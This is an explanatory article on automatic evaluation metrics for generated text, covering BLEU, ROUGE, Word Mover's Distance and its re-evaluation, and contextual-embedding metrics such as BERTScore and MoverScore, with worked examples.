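# Measuring whether generated text matches a reference in meaning: embedding-based and topic-based similarity metrics

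## Reference texts, shared words and shared meaning

Reference-based evaluation is a way of grading text written by a computer program. Someone first writes a good example of the text the program should produce, such as a translation of a sentence or a summary of a news article. This example is called the reference. The program then attempts the same task, and a formula called a metric compares its output, the candidate, with the reference and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known metrics, from the early 2000s, compare the wording of the two texts, while later ones are designed to compare their meaning.

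Metrics exist because human grading is slow. Lin noted in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a regular comparison of summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours of people's time. Developers cannot wait that long to find out whether a recent change helped.

The method suits tasks with a narrow range of right answers. Translation leaves some freedom of wording, but open-ended generation (stories, dialogue, long answers) also leaves freedom about what to say. If someone asks a chatbot what to cook tonight, lentil soup and an omelet are both good suggestions, but a reference about soup has almost nothing in common with a candidate about omelets. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, name this freedom as the main reason that generated text is hard to evaluate. Lan, Zhou and colleagues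 (2025) point out in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* that even a handful of references cannot cover all acceptable outputs. Comparing meanings instead of words solves only part of this problem, because a good meaning-based metric can recognize a reworded suggestion of soup but cannot tell that an omelet is an equally good answer.

### Counting shared word sequences

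BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) came out of machine translation. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the calculation. For each n from 1 to 4, count the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. BLEU is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty, BP:

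BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the candidate's. The penalty is meant to keep fragments from scoring too high. Against the reference "The President greets the press in Chicago", the four words "The President greets the" have perfect precision at every n, and the penalty lowers their score from 1 to 0.47.

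ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores for summaries. Lin turned the division round, so that the denominator comes from the reference:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the candidate matches) / (all n-grams in the reference)

BLEU therefore measures how much of the candidate appears in the reference, and ROUGE-N measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision, and ROUGE-L combines the two. In the examples below about presidents and cats, the candidate and reference are equally long, so precision and recall are equal.

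A standard example comes from *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015). With "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" as the candidate and "The President greets the press in Chicago" as the reference, the only shared words are "the" and "in". Each sentence has seven words, so p₁ and ROUGE-1 are both 2/7, or 0.29. No two neighboring words of the candidate appear together in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 0. BLEU is also 0, because it is a product and one of its factors is 0. (Such zeros are common on single sentences but rare when counts are added up over an entire test set before dividing, as Papineni and colleagues do.) The longest shared sequence is "the … in", so ROUGE-L is 0.29.

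All of the paraphrase's small credit comes from words with no content, so every score drops to 0 if one first removes these stop words, as Kusner and colleagues do. The candidate "the the the the the the the" gets the same scores as the paraphrase, 0.29 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0 on ROUGE-2 and BLEU, because the reference contains "the" twice. "The President greets the press in Tokyo" puts the event on the wrong continent but has n-gram precisions of 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4 and a BLEU score of 0.81.

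### Two opposite errors

Word overlap can fail in both directions. It can give a low score to a faithful paraphrase and a high score to a sentence that uses the right words to say something else. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, put both errors into one example. The reference is "The cat sat on a mat". By their account, ROUGE, edit distance and other word-based scores usually prefer "The mat sat on a cat" to "My cat sat on a rug", although the first is nonsense and the second nearly right. Counting by hand gives a more mixed result:

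| Score | "The mat sat on a cat" | "My cat sat on a rug" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.51 |
| Letters to change (edit distance) | 2 | 6 |

The nonsense sentence scores much higher on metrics that count only single words or letters. ROUGE-L does not distinguish between the two sentences. The metrics that use longer n-grams rank them correctly, because swapping "cat" and "mat" breaks most of the longer sequences.

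So longer n-grams give some protection against scrambling, but not reliably. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares one of the reference's three bigrams (n-grams of two words). The garbled "the gunman police killed" shares two, so its ROUGE-2 score is higher. ROUGE-L does better here, giving the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

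BLEU has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examines a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, with four human references. The candidate has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. It matches 15 of 18 single words, 10 of 17 bigrams, 5 of 16 trigrams and 3 of 15 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of about 0.42. Cutting the sentence wherever two neighboring words form no matching bigram leaves 18 − 10 = 8 pieces. Shuffling these pieces destroys no match, so at least 8! = 40,320 orderings score as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some longer translations in the same evaluation have more than 10^73 such orderings. Two of the candidate's words, "when" and "taken", occur in none of the references, so replacing them with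 "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score.

The paper also contains a real case of the opposite error. The reference reports that an Iranian official would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. Two judges rated how much of this meaning each candidate kept, on a scale up to 5. They gave one system's garbled version 3 and 2, and gave another candidate, which had all the information, 5 and 4. The better candidate has "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and BLEU gives no credit for either. The two candidates had roughly the same number of matching n-grams.

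Extra references help with synonyms because each one adds wordings that can match. They also make the test less strict, because a candidate that contains both "carry" from one reference and "take" from another can receive credit for both, even though they translate the same word of the source.

Despite all this, the old metrics remained in wide use. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 95 uses of BLEU and 92 of ROUGE, against 40 of BERTScore, the most popular embedding-based metric. For about 77% of all recorded metric uses, the papers gave no reason for the choice. Habit probably explains much of the old metrics' continued use, but they also take little compute, and on some tasks word overlap agrees with human graders better than embeddings do.

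### Words as vectors

To give "media" credit for matching "press", a metric needs a measure of how close two words are. Word embeddings provide one. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. A learning procedure computes the numbers from a large body of text alone, without a dictionary.

In word2vec, the system that Kusner and colleagues use, a small neural network tries to predict the neighbors of each word from the word itself. For a text of T words w₁ … w_T, training adjusts the embeddings so as to maximize

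(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_j log p(w_j | w_t)

where j runs over the positions near t. "Media" and "press" both turn up near words like "reporters" and "statement". A vector that predicts the neighbors of one will predict most neighbors of the other too, so the two vectors end up close together. The version that Kusner and colleagues used came from about 100 billion words of text and covers 3 million words and phrases. Some of its regularities are surprisingly neat: the vector for "Japan", minus "sushi", plus "Germany", lands near "bratwurst".

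The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Suppose "press" has the made-up two-dimensional vector (4, 3), "media" has (3, 4) and "Chicago" has (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The cosine of "press" and "media" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of "press" and "Chicago" is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. Doubling "press" to (8, 6) changes neither result, because cosine depends only on direction.

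The simplest way to compare sentences using word vectors is to average the vectors in each text and take the cosine of the two averages. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers used this method to evaluate dialogue before better networks arrived. It would give the Obama sentence a decent score, which corrects word overlap's tendency to undervalue paraphrases. But like word overlap, it ignores word order. "The mat sat on a cat" contains the same words as the reference, so its average is the same and the cosine is exactly 1.

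Contextual embeddings partly solve this problem. A larger network processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for each word in that context. Most metrics of this kind started from BERT, a network Google released in 2018. The word "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". Similarly, the "cat" that sits gets a somewhat different vector from the "cat" that something else sits on, so the scrambled sentence no longer matches perfectly. The size of the difference depends on the network, and the method doesn't guarantee that it is large enough.

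### Related texts and equivalent texts

The phrase "close in meaning" is ambiguous in a way that affects every metric built on embeddings. It can mean that two texts are related, in that they concern similar things, or that they are equivalent, in that they say the same thing.

Single words can also be related without being similar in meaning. *SimLex-999* (2014), a test set for word embeddings, gives the example of coffee and cups, which often go together although one is a drink and the other a container. "Cup" and "mug", by contrast, are similar. WordSim-353, an older and very popular test set, doesn't separate relatedness from similarity. It rates "coffee" and "cup" at 6.8 out of 10, above "car" and "train", which have far more in common, so an embedding that correctly represents "coffee" and "cup" as dissimilar gets a lower score. Training embeddings on neighboring words also tends to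 make "coffee" and "cup" look similar, because they appear in many of the same passages.

The equivalence of two sentences is usually scored on a scale from 0 to 5, which *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) sets out for a shared competition in measuring textual similarity. A 5 means that the sentences are completely equivalent, and a 4 means that they differ only in unimportant details. A 3 means that something important differs or is missing. A 2 means that the sentences are not equivalent but share some details, a 1 means that they share only a topic, and a 0 means that they are completely dissimilar. The example for 2 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". These sentences agree on nearly everything except the direction of flight, which is their main point.

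Relatedness is broader than similarity. *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of sentence pairs in 13 languages, gives the example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon", which are related but would get a low similarity score. People judge relatedness consistently. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related*, collected comparative judgments on 5,500 English sentence pairs, and when they repeated the annotation, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84.

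Whether a metric should measure equivalence or relatedness depends on the task. A translation should be equivalent to its reference, and one that is only related to it is wrong. In open-ended generation, requiring equivalence is too strict, since a good answer may differ from the reference in content. For example, the sentence about feeling better is a good reply to the one about the cold, even though it doesn't paraphrase it. But a metric that gives high scores to related text will also give them to answers that are on topic but factually wrong.

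Equivalence also depends on whether each text follows from the other. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) distinguishes graded similarity from entailment, where the information in one text follows from the information in another. Entailment can hold in only one direction. If the President is in Chicago, he is in Illinois, but a President in Illinois may be in Springfield. Kusner and colleagues correctly say that their two sentences convey "nearly" the same information, since the match also depends on Obama being president at the time. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot express a one-way relation.

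### Checking the scores

Perplexity often appears in the same tables as BLEU and ROUGE, but it measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If four words get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options at every step. A low perplexity suggests that a candidate is fluent. Perplexity needs no reference and is not evidence that the meaning is correct, since a fluent sentence about Tokyo can be as predictable as one about Chicago.

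Researchers test whether a metric tracks quality by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same texts or systems. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it depends only on the order. Suppose people rate four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson is 0.90 because the jump to the last score keeps the points from forming a straight line.

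Both numbers can mislead when there are few points. Papineni and colleagues reported Pearson correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between BLEU and two groups of human judges for Chinese-to-English translation. But they compared only five translators, two of them human, and a wide gap between people and the machines of 2002 would by itself raise the correlation. Callison-Burch and colleagues found an outlier that lowered it. Across seven entries in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the squared Pearson correlation between BLEU and ratings of preserved meaning was 0.14, but it rose to 0.87 when one entry was excluded. English speakers had helped select and edit that system's output, and the judges ranked it first while BLEU ranked it sixth. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, so BLEU ordered similar systems well but misranked the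 one that worked differently.

When a test has only two kinds of case, such as paraphrases and non-paraphrases, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If the paraphrases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the non-paraphrases score 0.7 and 0.3, the paraphrase scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. Like Spearman correlation, AUROC ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a metric that gives every paraphrase 0.92 and everything else 0.91 has a perfect AUROC of 1.

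### Ways of comparing meaning

Metrics that go beyond shared words differ mainly in the unit they compare. Some match each word in the candidate with its nearest counterpart in the reference, then combine the closeness of the pairs. Word Mover's Distance, for example, finds the least total distance that the words of one text must travel to become those of the other. Matching lets a reader trace a score back to particular pairs, such as "media" with "press".

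Other metrics encode each sentence as a single vector and compare the two vectors with a single cosine calculation. A network trained to produce these vectors can take word order and grammar into account. However, it is hard to tell which word lowered the score, and a small but decisive detail may barely change the vector.

Topic models give the coarsest comparison. They group words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics, and describe each text by its proportion of each topic. The Obama sentence and the President sentence would probably both come out as mostly politics with some journalism. So would a sentence in which the press greets the President, or one in which the President refuses to meet the press. Topics therefore measure relatedness, and they suit long documents better than single sentences, which contain too few words to estimate the proportions well.

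## Word Mover's Distance

Word Mover's Distance (WMD) measures how far the words of one text must travel through the embedding space to become the words of another. Kusner and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for comparing documents, and other researchers soon applied it to generated text. It is a special case of the older Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least work needed to move piles of earth into holes of the same total volume. The work for each load is its weight times the distance it moves. In WMD, the candidate's words are the piles and the reference's words are the holes. Later metrics such as MoverScore and Sentence Mover's Similarity keep this transport step but change what is moved.

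### From two texts to one number

The first step is to delete stop words from both texts. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" becomes *Obama, speaks, media, Illinois*, and "The President greets the press in Chicago" becomes *President, greets, press, Chicago*. Words without an embedding must also be deleted.

Each remaining word then gets a weight equal to its share of the text. If word i occurs n_i times, its weight is

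d_i = n_i / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

so the weights in each text sum to 1. In both example sentences, every word weighs 1/4.

The next step is to measure the distance from each word of the candidate to each word of the reference. WMD uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

c(i, j) = |x_i − x_j|

where x_i is the embedding of word i. With the made-up vectors from the cosine example, (4, 3) for "press", (3, 4) for "media" and (−3, 4) for "Chicago", "press" is √2 = 1.41 from "media" and √50 = 7.07 from "Chicago". Unlike cosine, Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors. If one scales every vector to length 1, the two measures agree about which words are closest, because then |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

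What remains is to find the cheapest plan for moving the weights. Let T_ij be the amount of weight that travels from candidate word i to reference word j, and let d′_j be the weight of reference word j. WMD is the smallest possible value of

Σ_i Σ_j T_ij × c(i, j)

where no T_ij is negative and the plan satisfies two constraints:

- Outgoing: Σ_j T_ij = d_i for every candidate word i. Each candidate word sends away exactly its own weight.
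- Incoming: Σ_i T_ij = d′_j for every reference word j. Each reference word receives exactly its own weight.

Without these constraints, moving nothing would minimize the total weighted distance. That total and the constraints are linear in the unknowns T_ij, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

WMD needs no graded examples, and the only settings to choose are the embeddings and the stop words. Because the weights sum to 1, WMD is a weighted average distance, so it doesn't automatically grow with the length of the texts. Like cosine similarity, it is symmetric, so it cannot express one-way entailment.

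### The Obama sentence, term by term

Kusner and colleagues work through their example with word2vec embeddings. The cheapest plan sends each word of the Obama sentence to its obvious counterpart. Multiplying each contribution by 4 recovers the distance between the two words:

| Movement | Distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama → President | 1.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| speaks → greets | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
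| media → press | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Illinois → Chicago | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| **WMD** | | | **1.07** |

An unrelated sentence, "The band gave a concert in Japan", serves as a comparison. Its four contributions are 0.49, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.28, for a total of 1.63. The last comes from moving "Japan" to "Chicago", which is a greater distance than moving "Illinois" there. With stop words removed, a word-overlap metric gives both sentences 0. WMD ranks them correctly, and the table shows why.

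When the texts differ in length, words have to split their weight. "Obama speaks in Illinois" has three content words, each weighing 1/3, while each word of the reference can receive only 1/4. Each candidate word therefore has 1/12 left over after filling its counterpart, and the three leftovers together make up the 1/4 that "press" needs. The total distance is 1.30. If the weight moves this way, the three obvious movements contribute 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.87, as before, and filling "press" from three unsuitable words adds the other 0.43, compared with 0.20 when it was filled from "media".

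Leaving out the media therefore moves the score about two-fifths of the way from the paraphrase to the unrelated sentence, although the shorter sentence contains nothing false. Kusner and colleagues suspect that short texts exaggerate this effect, since a longer document is likely to contain other words close to the missing one. Many generated texts are single sentences, for which the exaggeration would be greatest.

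### Two cheaper lower bounds

Solving the transport problem takes time proportional to p³ log p on average, where p is the number of distinct words. Doubling the number of distinct words therefore multiplies the time by more than eight. This is manageable for one candidate and one reference, but searching a collection for similar documents can take millions of comparisons. Wu, Yen and colleagues (2018) report in *Word Mover's Embedding* that classifying a collection of about 19,000 newsgroup posts with WMD took about 38,000 seconds, or more than ten hours.

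Kusner and colleagues give two cheaper distances that can never exceed the exact one. The word centroid distance is the distance between the weighted average vectors of the two texts:

WCD = |Σ_i d_i x_i − Σ_j d′_j x_j|

To see why it is a lower bound, take any plan that satisfies both constraints. A detour is never shorter than a straight line, so adding up the lengths of all the movements gives at least as much as adding up the movements as arrows and then measuring the length of the result:

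Σ T_ij |x_i − x_j| ≥ |Σ T_ij (x_i − x_j)|

On the right-hand side, the outgoing constraint turns the total weight on each x_i into d_i, and the incoming constraint turns the total weight on each x_j into d′_j, which leaves the centroid distance. The bound can be very loose because opposite movements cancel out. Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, with the candidate's two words at −1 and 1 and the reference's only word at 0. Each half of the candidate's weight has to travel a distance of 1, so WMD is 1, but both centroids are at 0, so the centroid distance is 0.

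The relaxed distance drops one of the two constraints. Without the incoming constraint, reference words can receive any amount of weight, so the best plan sends each candidate word's whole weight to the nearest reference word, and no linear program is needed. The result is a lower bound on the exact distance because every plan that satisfies both constraints is still allowed, and allowing more plans cannot raise the minimum.

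Dropping the outgoing constraint instead gives a second bound, in which each reference word receives all its weight from the nearest candidate word. The relaxed distance is the larger of the two bounds. They can differ when one text contains the other. If the candidate is "Obama speaks in Illinois" and the reference is "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois", the first bound is 0 because every candidate word appears in the reference. The second bound is positive because "media" has to receive its weight from a different word. Even the larger bound is 0 when two texts contain the same words in different proportions. For example, "Press press Chicago" and "press Chicago Chicago" have a relaxed distance of 0, although the exact plan has to move a third of the weight from "press" to "Chicago".

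| Distance | Time grows with | Average size relative to WMD |
|---|---|---|
| WMD | p³ log p | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | p² | 0.96 |
| Centroid | p × number of embedding dimensions | 0.30 |

The sizes are averages from Kusner and colleagues' experiments. They use the centroid distance to select promising documents and the relaxed distance to discard documents that cannot be among the nearest. On some collections this rules out up to 95% of the documents, and the search still finds exactly the same neighbors, typically two to five times faster. The two distances can also speed up the scoring of generated text. *EffEval* (2022), a study of the computational efficiency of translation metrics, considers both as replacements for WMD inside MoverScore.

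### Blindness to word order

The weights d_i record which words a text contains and how often, but not where they stand. So if two sentences consist of the same words, WMD cannot distinguish them. Take "The press greets the President in Chicago" as a candidate for the reference "The President greets the press in Chicago". Both reduce to the same four words with a weight of 1/4 each. The plan that leaves every word where it is satisfies both constraints and costs

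1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 = 0

and no plan can cost less than 0. The distance is therefore exactly 0, as it would be for a perfect copy of the reference. "The mat sat on a cat" is likewise at distance 0 from "The cat sat on a mat".

Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, compared the Obama sentence with the correct paraphrase and with the swapped version, in which the press greets the President. They used embeddings from BERT's input layer, which put the distances on a different scale. The Obama sentence was 12.54 from the paraphrase and 12.55 from the swapped version. The distances probably differ slightly because BERT's input vectors contain a small component for each word's position. Contextual embeddings from BERT's last layer hardly helped, with distances of 9.17 and 9.26.

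Their fix makes the transport plan account for relations between words. It uses BERT's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word in a sentence draws on each other word. The revised distance adds a penalty when two strongly linked candidate words are matched to two weakly linked reference words, or the reverse. In the swapped sentence, the press is now doing the greeting, so matching "Obama" with "press" gives a lower total distance, even though the embeddings of those two words are further apart. The combined distances are 7.26 for the true paraphrase and 8.03 for the swapped sentence.

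Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested the modification on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but are not always paraphrases. With input-layer embeddings, AUROC rose by an average of 0.10 on pairs from Quora and 0.05 on pairs from Wikipedia. With last-layer embeddings, the gain was below 0.01, probably because those vectors already reflect some of the word order. On a standard test of graded sentence similarity, agreement with human ratings fell slightly. In that test, the number of shared words already tracks similarity closely, and few pairs depend on word order. Structure can also mislead, since "I don't think it makes sense" and "it doesn't make sense" have different structures but nearly the same meaning.

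Ignoring word order is sometimes an advantage. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) scored a caption about a man with a life jacket in a small boat on a lake against a reference about a man in a canoe. Moving the boat and the lake to the front of the caption did not change its meaning, and the WMD-based score correctly stayed at 0.19, while BLEU fell from 0.45 to 0.26. However, WMD does not distinguish this harmless rearrangement from a swap of subject and object.

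### Sorting documents into categories

Kusner and colleagues tested WMD on document classification rather than generated text. They used k-nearest-neighbor classification, which gives a new document the most common label among the k labeled documents closest to it. Werner and Laber (2019) used the same test in *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants*, citing its simplicity and reproducibility. The classifier learns very little, so the results depend mostly on the distance measure.

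The eight datasets were BBC sports articles, tweets, recipes, medical abstracts, sentences from academic papers, Reuters news stories, Amazon reviews and newsgroup posts. Most labels were for subject matter, such as the sport or the type of product. Kusner and colleagues compared WMD with seven other ways of representing documents. The simplest was word counting, which represents a document by how often each word occurs. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also counts words but gives less weight to those that occur in many documents.

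WMD had the lowest error on six of the eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, its error was 0.42 times that of word counting. The closest competing method, which compresses word counts into fewer dimensions, had a ratio of 0.49, and the relaxed distance on its own had 0.45. One of the two exceptions was the medical abstracts, where Kusner and colleagues suggest that many technical terms had no embedding and were left out of the calculation. A metric for generated text that uses WMD has the same weakness. If a candidate gets the name of a rare drug wrong and neither the wrong name nor the correct one has an embedding, the mistake doesn't affect the score.

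The error also depended on the text used to train the embeddings. On recipes, it was 45.1% with vectors learned from news text and 52.7% with vectors learned from machine-learning papers.

### The re-evaluation

Sato, Yamada and Kashima thought these results looked too good, so they repeated the experiments for their 2021 paper, *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*. Word counting and TF-IDF had long worked well for classifying documents, yet WMD appeared to be ten times better on one dataset. TF-IDF had also performed worse than plain word counting on several datasets, contrary to long experience.

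The main cause was normalization. WMD starts by dividing each word count by the length of the document, but Kusner and colleagues had left the counts raw for the two baselines. Suppose document A contains "press" and "Chicago" once each, B contains each of them ten times, and C contains "band" and "concert" once each. With raw counts, the Euclidean distance from A to B is √(9² + 9²) = 12.7, while the distance from A to C is only 2. A short text about the press in Chicago is therefore closer to a short text about a concert than to a long text on the same subject. Dividing by length makes A and B identical.

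Sato and colleagues normalized the counts and measured the distance between two documents by adding up the absolute differences in their word weights, Σ |d_i − d′_i|. They then repeated the classification. The table gives the error rates in percent:

| Dataset | Raw counts | Normalized counts | Normalized TF-IDF | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC sports articles | 19.4 | 3.9 | **2.8** | 5.1 |
| Tweets | 34.2 | 30.0 | **28.9** | 29.6 |
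| Recipes | 60.0 | 43.4 | **40.1** | 42.9 |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6 | 44.1 | **37.8** | 44.5 |
| Academic papers | 35.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | **2.9** |
| Reuters news | 11.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| Amazon reviews | 28.2 | 10.4 | 8.0 | **7.4** |
| Newsgroup posts | 57.7 | 29.1 | **25.9** | 26.8 |

TF-IDF beats WMD on five of the eight datasets, and even normalized word counting beats it on two. The gap on tweets is only 0.7 points, less than the variation between random splits of the data, but on medical abstracts it is nearly 7 points. The baselines improved, while WMD's own results held up well, and Wu and colleagues had also reproduced them.

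On average, WMD's error was 0.917 times that of normalized word counting. This improvement of about 8% seems to be real, but it is much smaller than the 58% originally reported. With TF-IDF weights instead of plain word shares, WMD has the lowest average error of all the methods, about 6% below that of TF-IDF alone. Sato and colleagues conclude that WMD may be worth the computation it requires when accuracy matters most, but not when speed does.

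Sato and colleagues also found duplicates in the data. Of the 9,152 medical abstracts, 3,116 had at least one identical copy, because an abstract that belonged to several disease groups appeared once for each. A text-based classifier can't label both copies correctly if their labels differ. Other duplicates appeared in both the training and test sets. After they removed the duplicates, WMD's advantage over normalized word counting shrank to about 5%, and TF-IDF still won on the same five datasets.

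### Word counting as a special case

Sato and colleagues also prove that comparing normalized word counts is a special case of WMD that ignores word meanings. Suppose the embedding distances are replaced with a distance of 0 between a word and itself and 2 between any two different words, so that "media" and "band" are equally far from "press". WMD then equals Σ |d_i − d′_i|, the L1 distance between the two texts' normalized word counts.

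The proof uses the weight s that the two texts share, which is the sum of min(d_i, d′_i) over all words. The best plan leaves all of this weight in place. If some weight left "press" while other weight arrived there, the two movements would cost 4 per unit. Leaving the first load at "press" and sending the second directly to the first one's destination would cost at most 2. The remaining 1 − s moves at a cost of 2 per unit, so the total is 2 − 2s. Since |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b) and each text's weights sum to 1, Σ |d_i − d′_i| is also 2 − 2s.

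For example, "The President greets the press in Tokyo" shares three of its four content words with the reference about Chicago, so s is 3/4 and the distance is 0.5, whichever way one calculates it. The Obama and concert sentences share no content words with the reference, so both get the maximum distance of 2.

Any difference between WMD and normalized word counting must therefore come from the embedding distances, so the 8% measures what the embeddings contribute to this task. The contribution is small, probably because most pairs of different words are about equally far apart. In a space with 300 dimensions, most pairs of word vectors are almost at right angles. When Sato and colleagues plotted the distances that words travel in WMD, they found one peak at 0, for identical words, and another around 1, for different words. This is close to word counting, which treats any two words as either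 identical or completely different, and WMD was strongly correlated with the word-counting distance. Results with GloVe embeddings were similar.

The Obama example shows that Word Mover's Distance can give little credit for a synonym. The code for the original experiments scaled all vectors to length 1, a step that the paper did not mention. On that scale, two words whose vectors are at right angles are 1.41 apart. "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band", which is not much further. (The 1.80 in the worked example probably comes from vectors without this scaling.) "Speaks" is 0.978 from "greets". If the reference is "Obama greets", Sato and colleagues' calculation gives a distance of (1.174 + 0.978)/2 = 1.08 for "President speaks" and (1.342 + 0)/2 = 0.67 for "band greets". The second candidate has the wrong subject but is closer to the reference because it repeats "greets"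 exactly.

Like BLEU, WMD ranks the Tokyo sentence above the Obama sentence. Moving "Tokyo" to "Chicago" adds at most about 1.41/4 = 0.35 to the distance, assuming that the two cities' vectors are no more than a right angle apart. In the Obama sentence, "Obama" and "speaks" alone add (1.174 + 0.978)/4 = 0.54. WMD ranks a paraphrase above an unrelated sentence, but it can still rank a wrong sentence that reuses most of the reference's words above the paraphrase.

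Reducing the embeddings to five dimensions removes the resemblance to word counting, but also much of the information about words. With five dimensions, the classification error was 1.77 times that of normalized word counting.

### From classifying documents to scoring text

WMD's success at classification shows that it tends to place documents on the same subject near each other, which is evidence that it measures relatedness. Two articles about cricket should be neighbors even if they report different matches with different winners, but a metric for translations or summaries has to tell them apart. Classification also doesn't test for the failure that the swapped President sentence exposes, because word order rarely changes what a document is about.

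In seven of the eight datasets, the documents are also longer than a typical generated sentence. They average between 36 and 117 distinct words, so one poor match has little effect. The tweets in the remaining dataset are closer in length, with about ten distinct words each, and on them WMD and the two normalized baselines all have error rates between 28.9% and 30.0%. A nearest-neighbor classifier also needs only the order of the distances, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether 1.07 is a good score for a candidate.

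The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of distance. When Sato and colleagues gave closer neighbors more votes, normalized word counting improved by 11%, a larger gain than replacing it with WMD had produced.

Kilickaya and colleagues turned WMD into a similarity score and compared it with expert ratings of 5,822 image captions. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.44 for both BLEU and ROUGE. SPICE, a caption metric that compares the objects and relations mentioned, reached 0.64. On a larger collection, the correlations were closer together, with 0.43 for WMD, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.39 for ROUGE.

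They also tested whether each metric could pick out the correct caption when the alternative was wrong. WMD succeeded in 83% of cases and BLEU in 73%. But the wrong captions either put a different person or place into the correct caption or described another picture with a similar person or place. All of them added new words, which WMD can detect. None simply swapped the roles of the people and things in the correct caption, which would have given both captions the same WMD score.

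## Matching words in context: BERTScore, MoverScore and Sentence Mover's Similarity

Word Mover's Distance gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs, which is why it cannot distinguish sentences that differ only in who greeted whom. In 2019, several research groups still matched words but took the vectors from networks that first process the whole sentence. BERTScore is the best known of the resulting metrics. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 44% of recent papers on summarization, behind only ROUGE at 79%.

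### What context adds and what it costs

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, collects human ratings of the systems that compete there. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, used its 2017 data to run one transport calculation with several kinds of word vector. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with ratings of individual sentences, for translations into English from seven languages:

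| Word vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| word2vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.471 |
| ELMo (an early contextual network) | 0.631 |
| BERT | 0.725 |
| BERT with extra training on MNLI | 0.743 |

MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. BLEU's correlation on the same data was 0.481, so the transport calculation with fixed vectors was no better than counting n-grams, and the improvement came from changing the vectors.

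Contextual embeddings also capture some information about word order. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested BERTScore on 667 of the scrambled Quora pairs in PAWS. It had an AUROC of 0.685, while BLEU had 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

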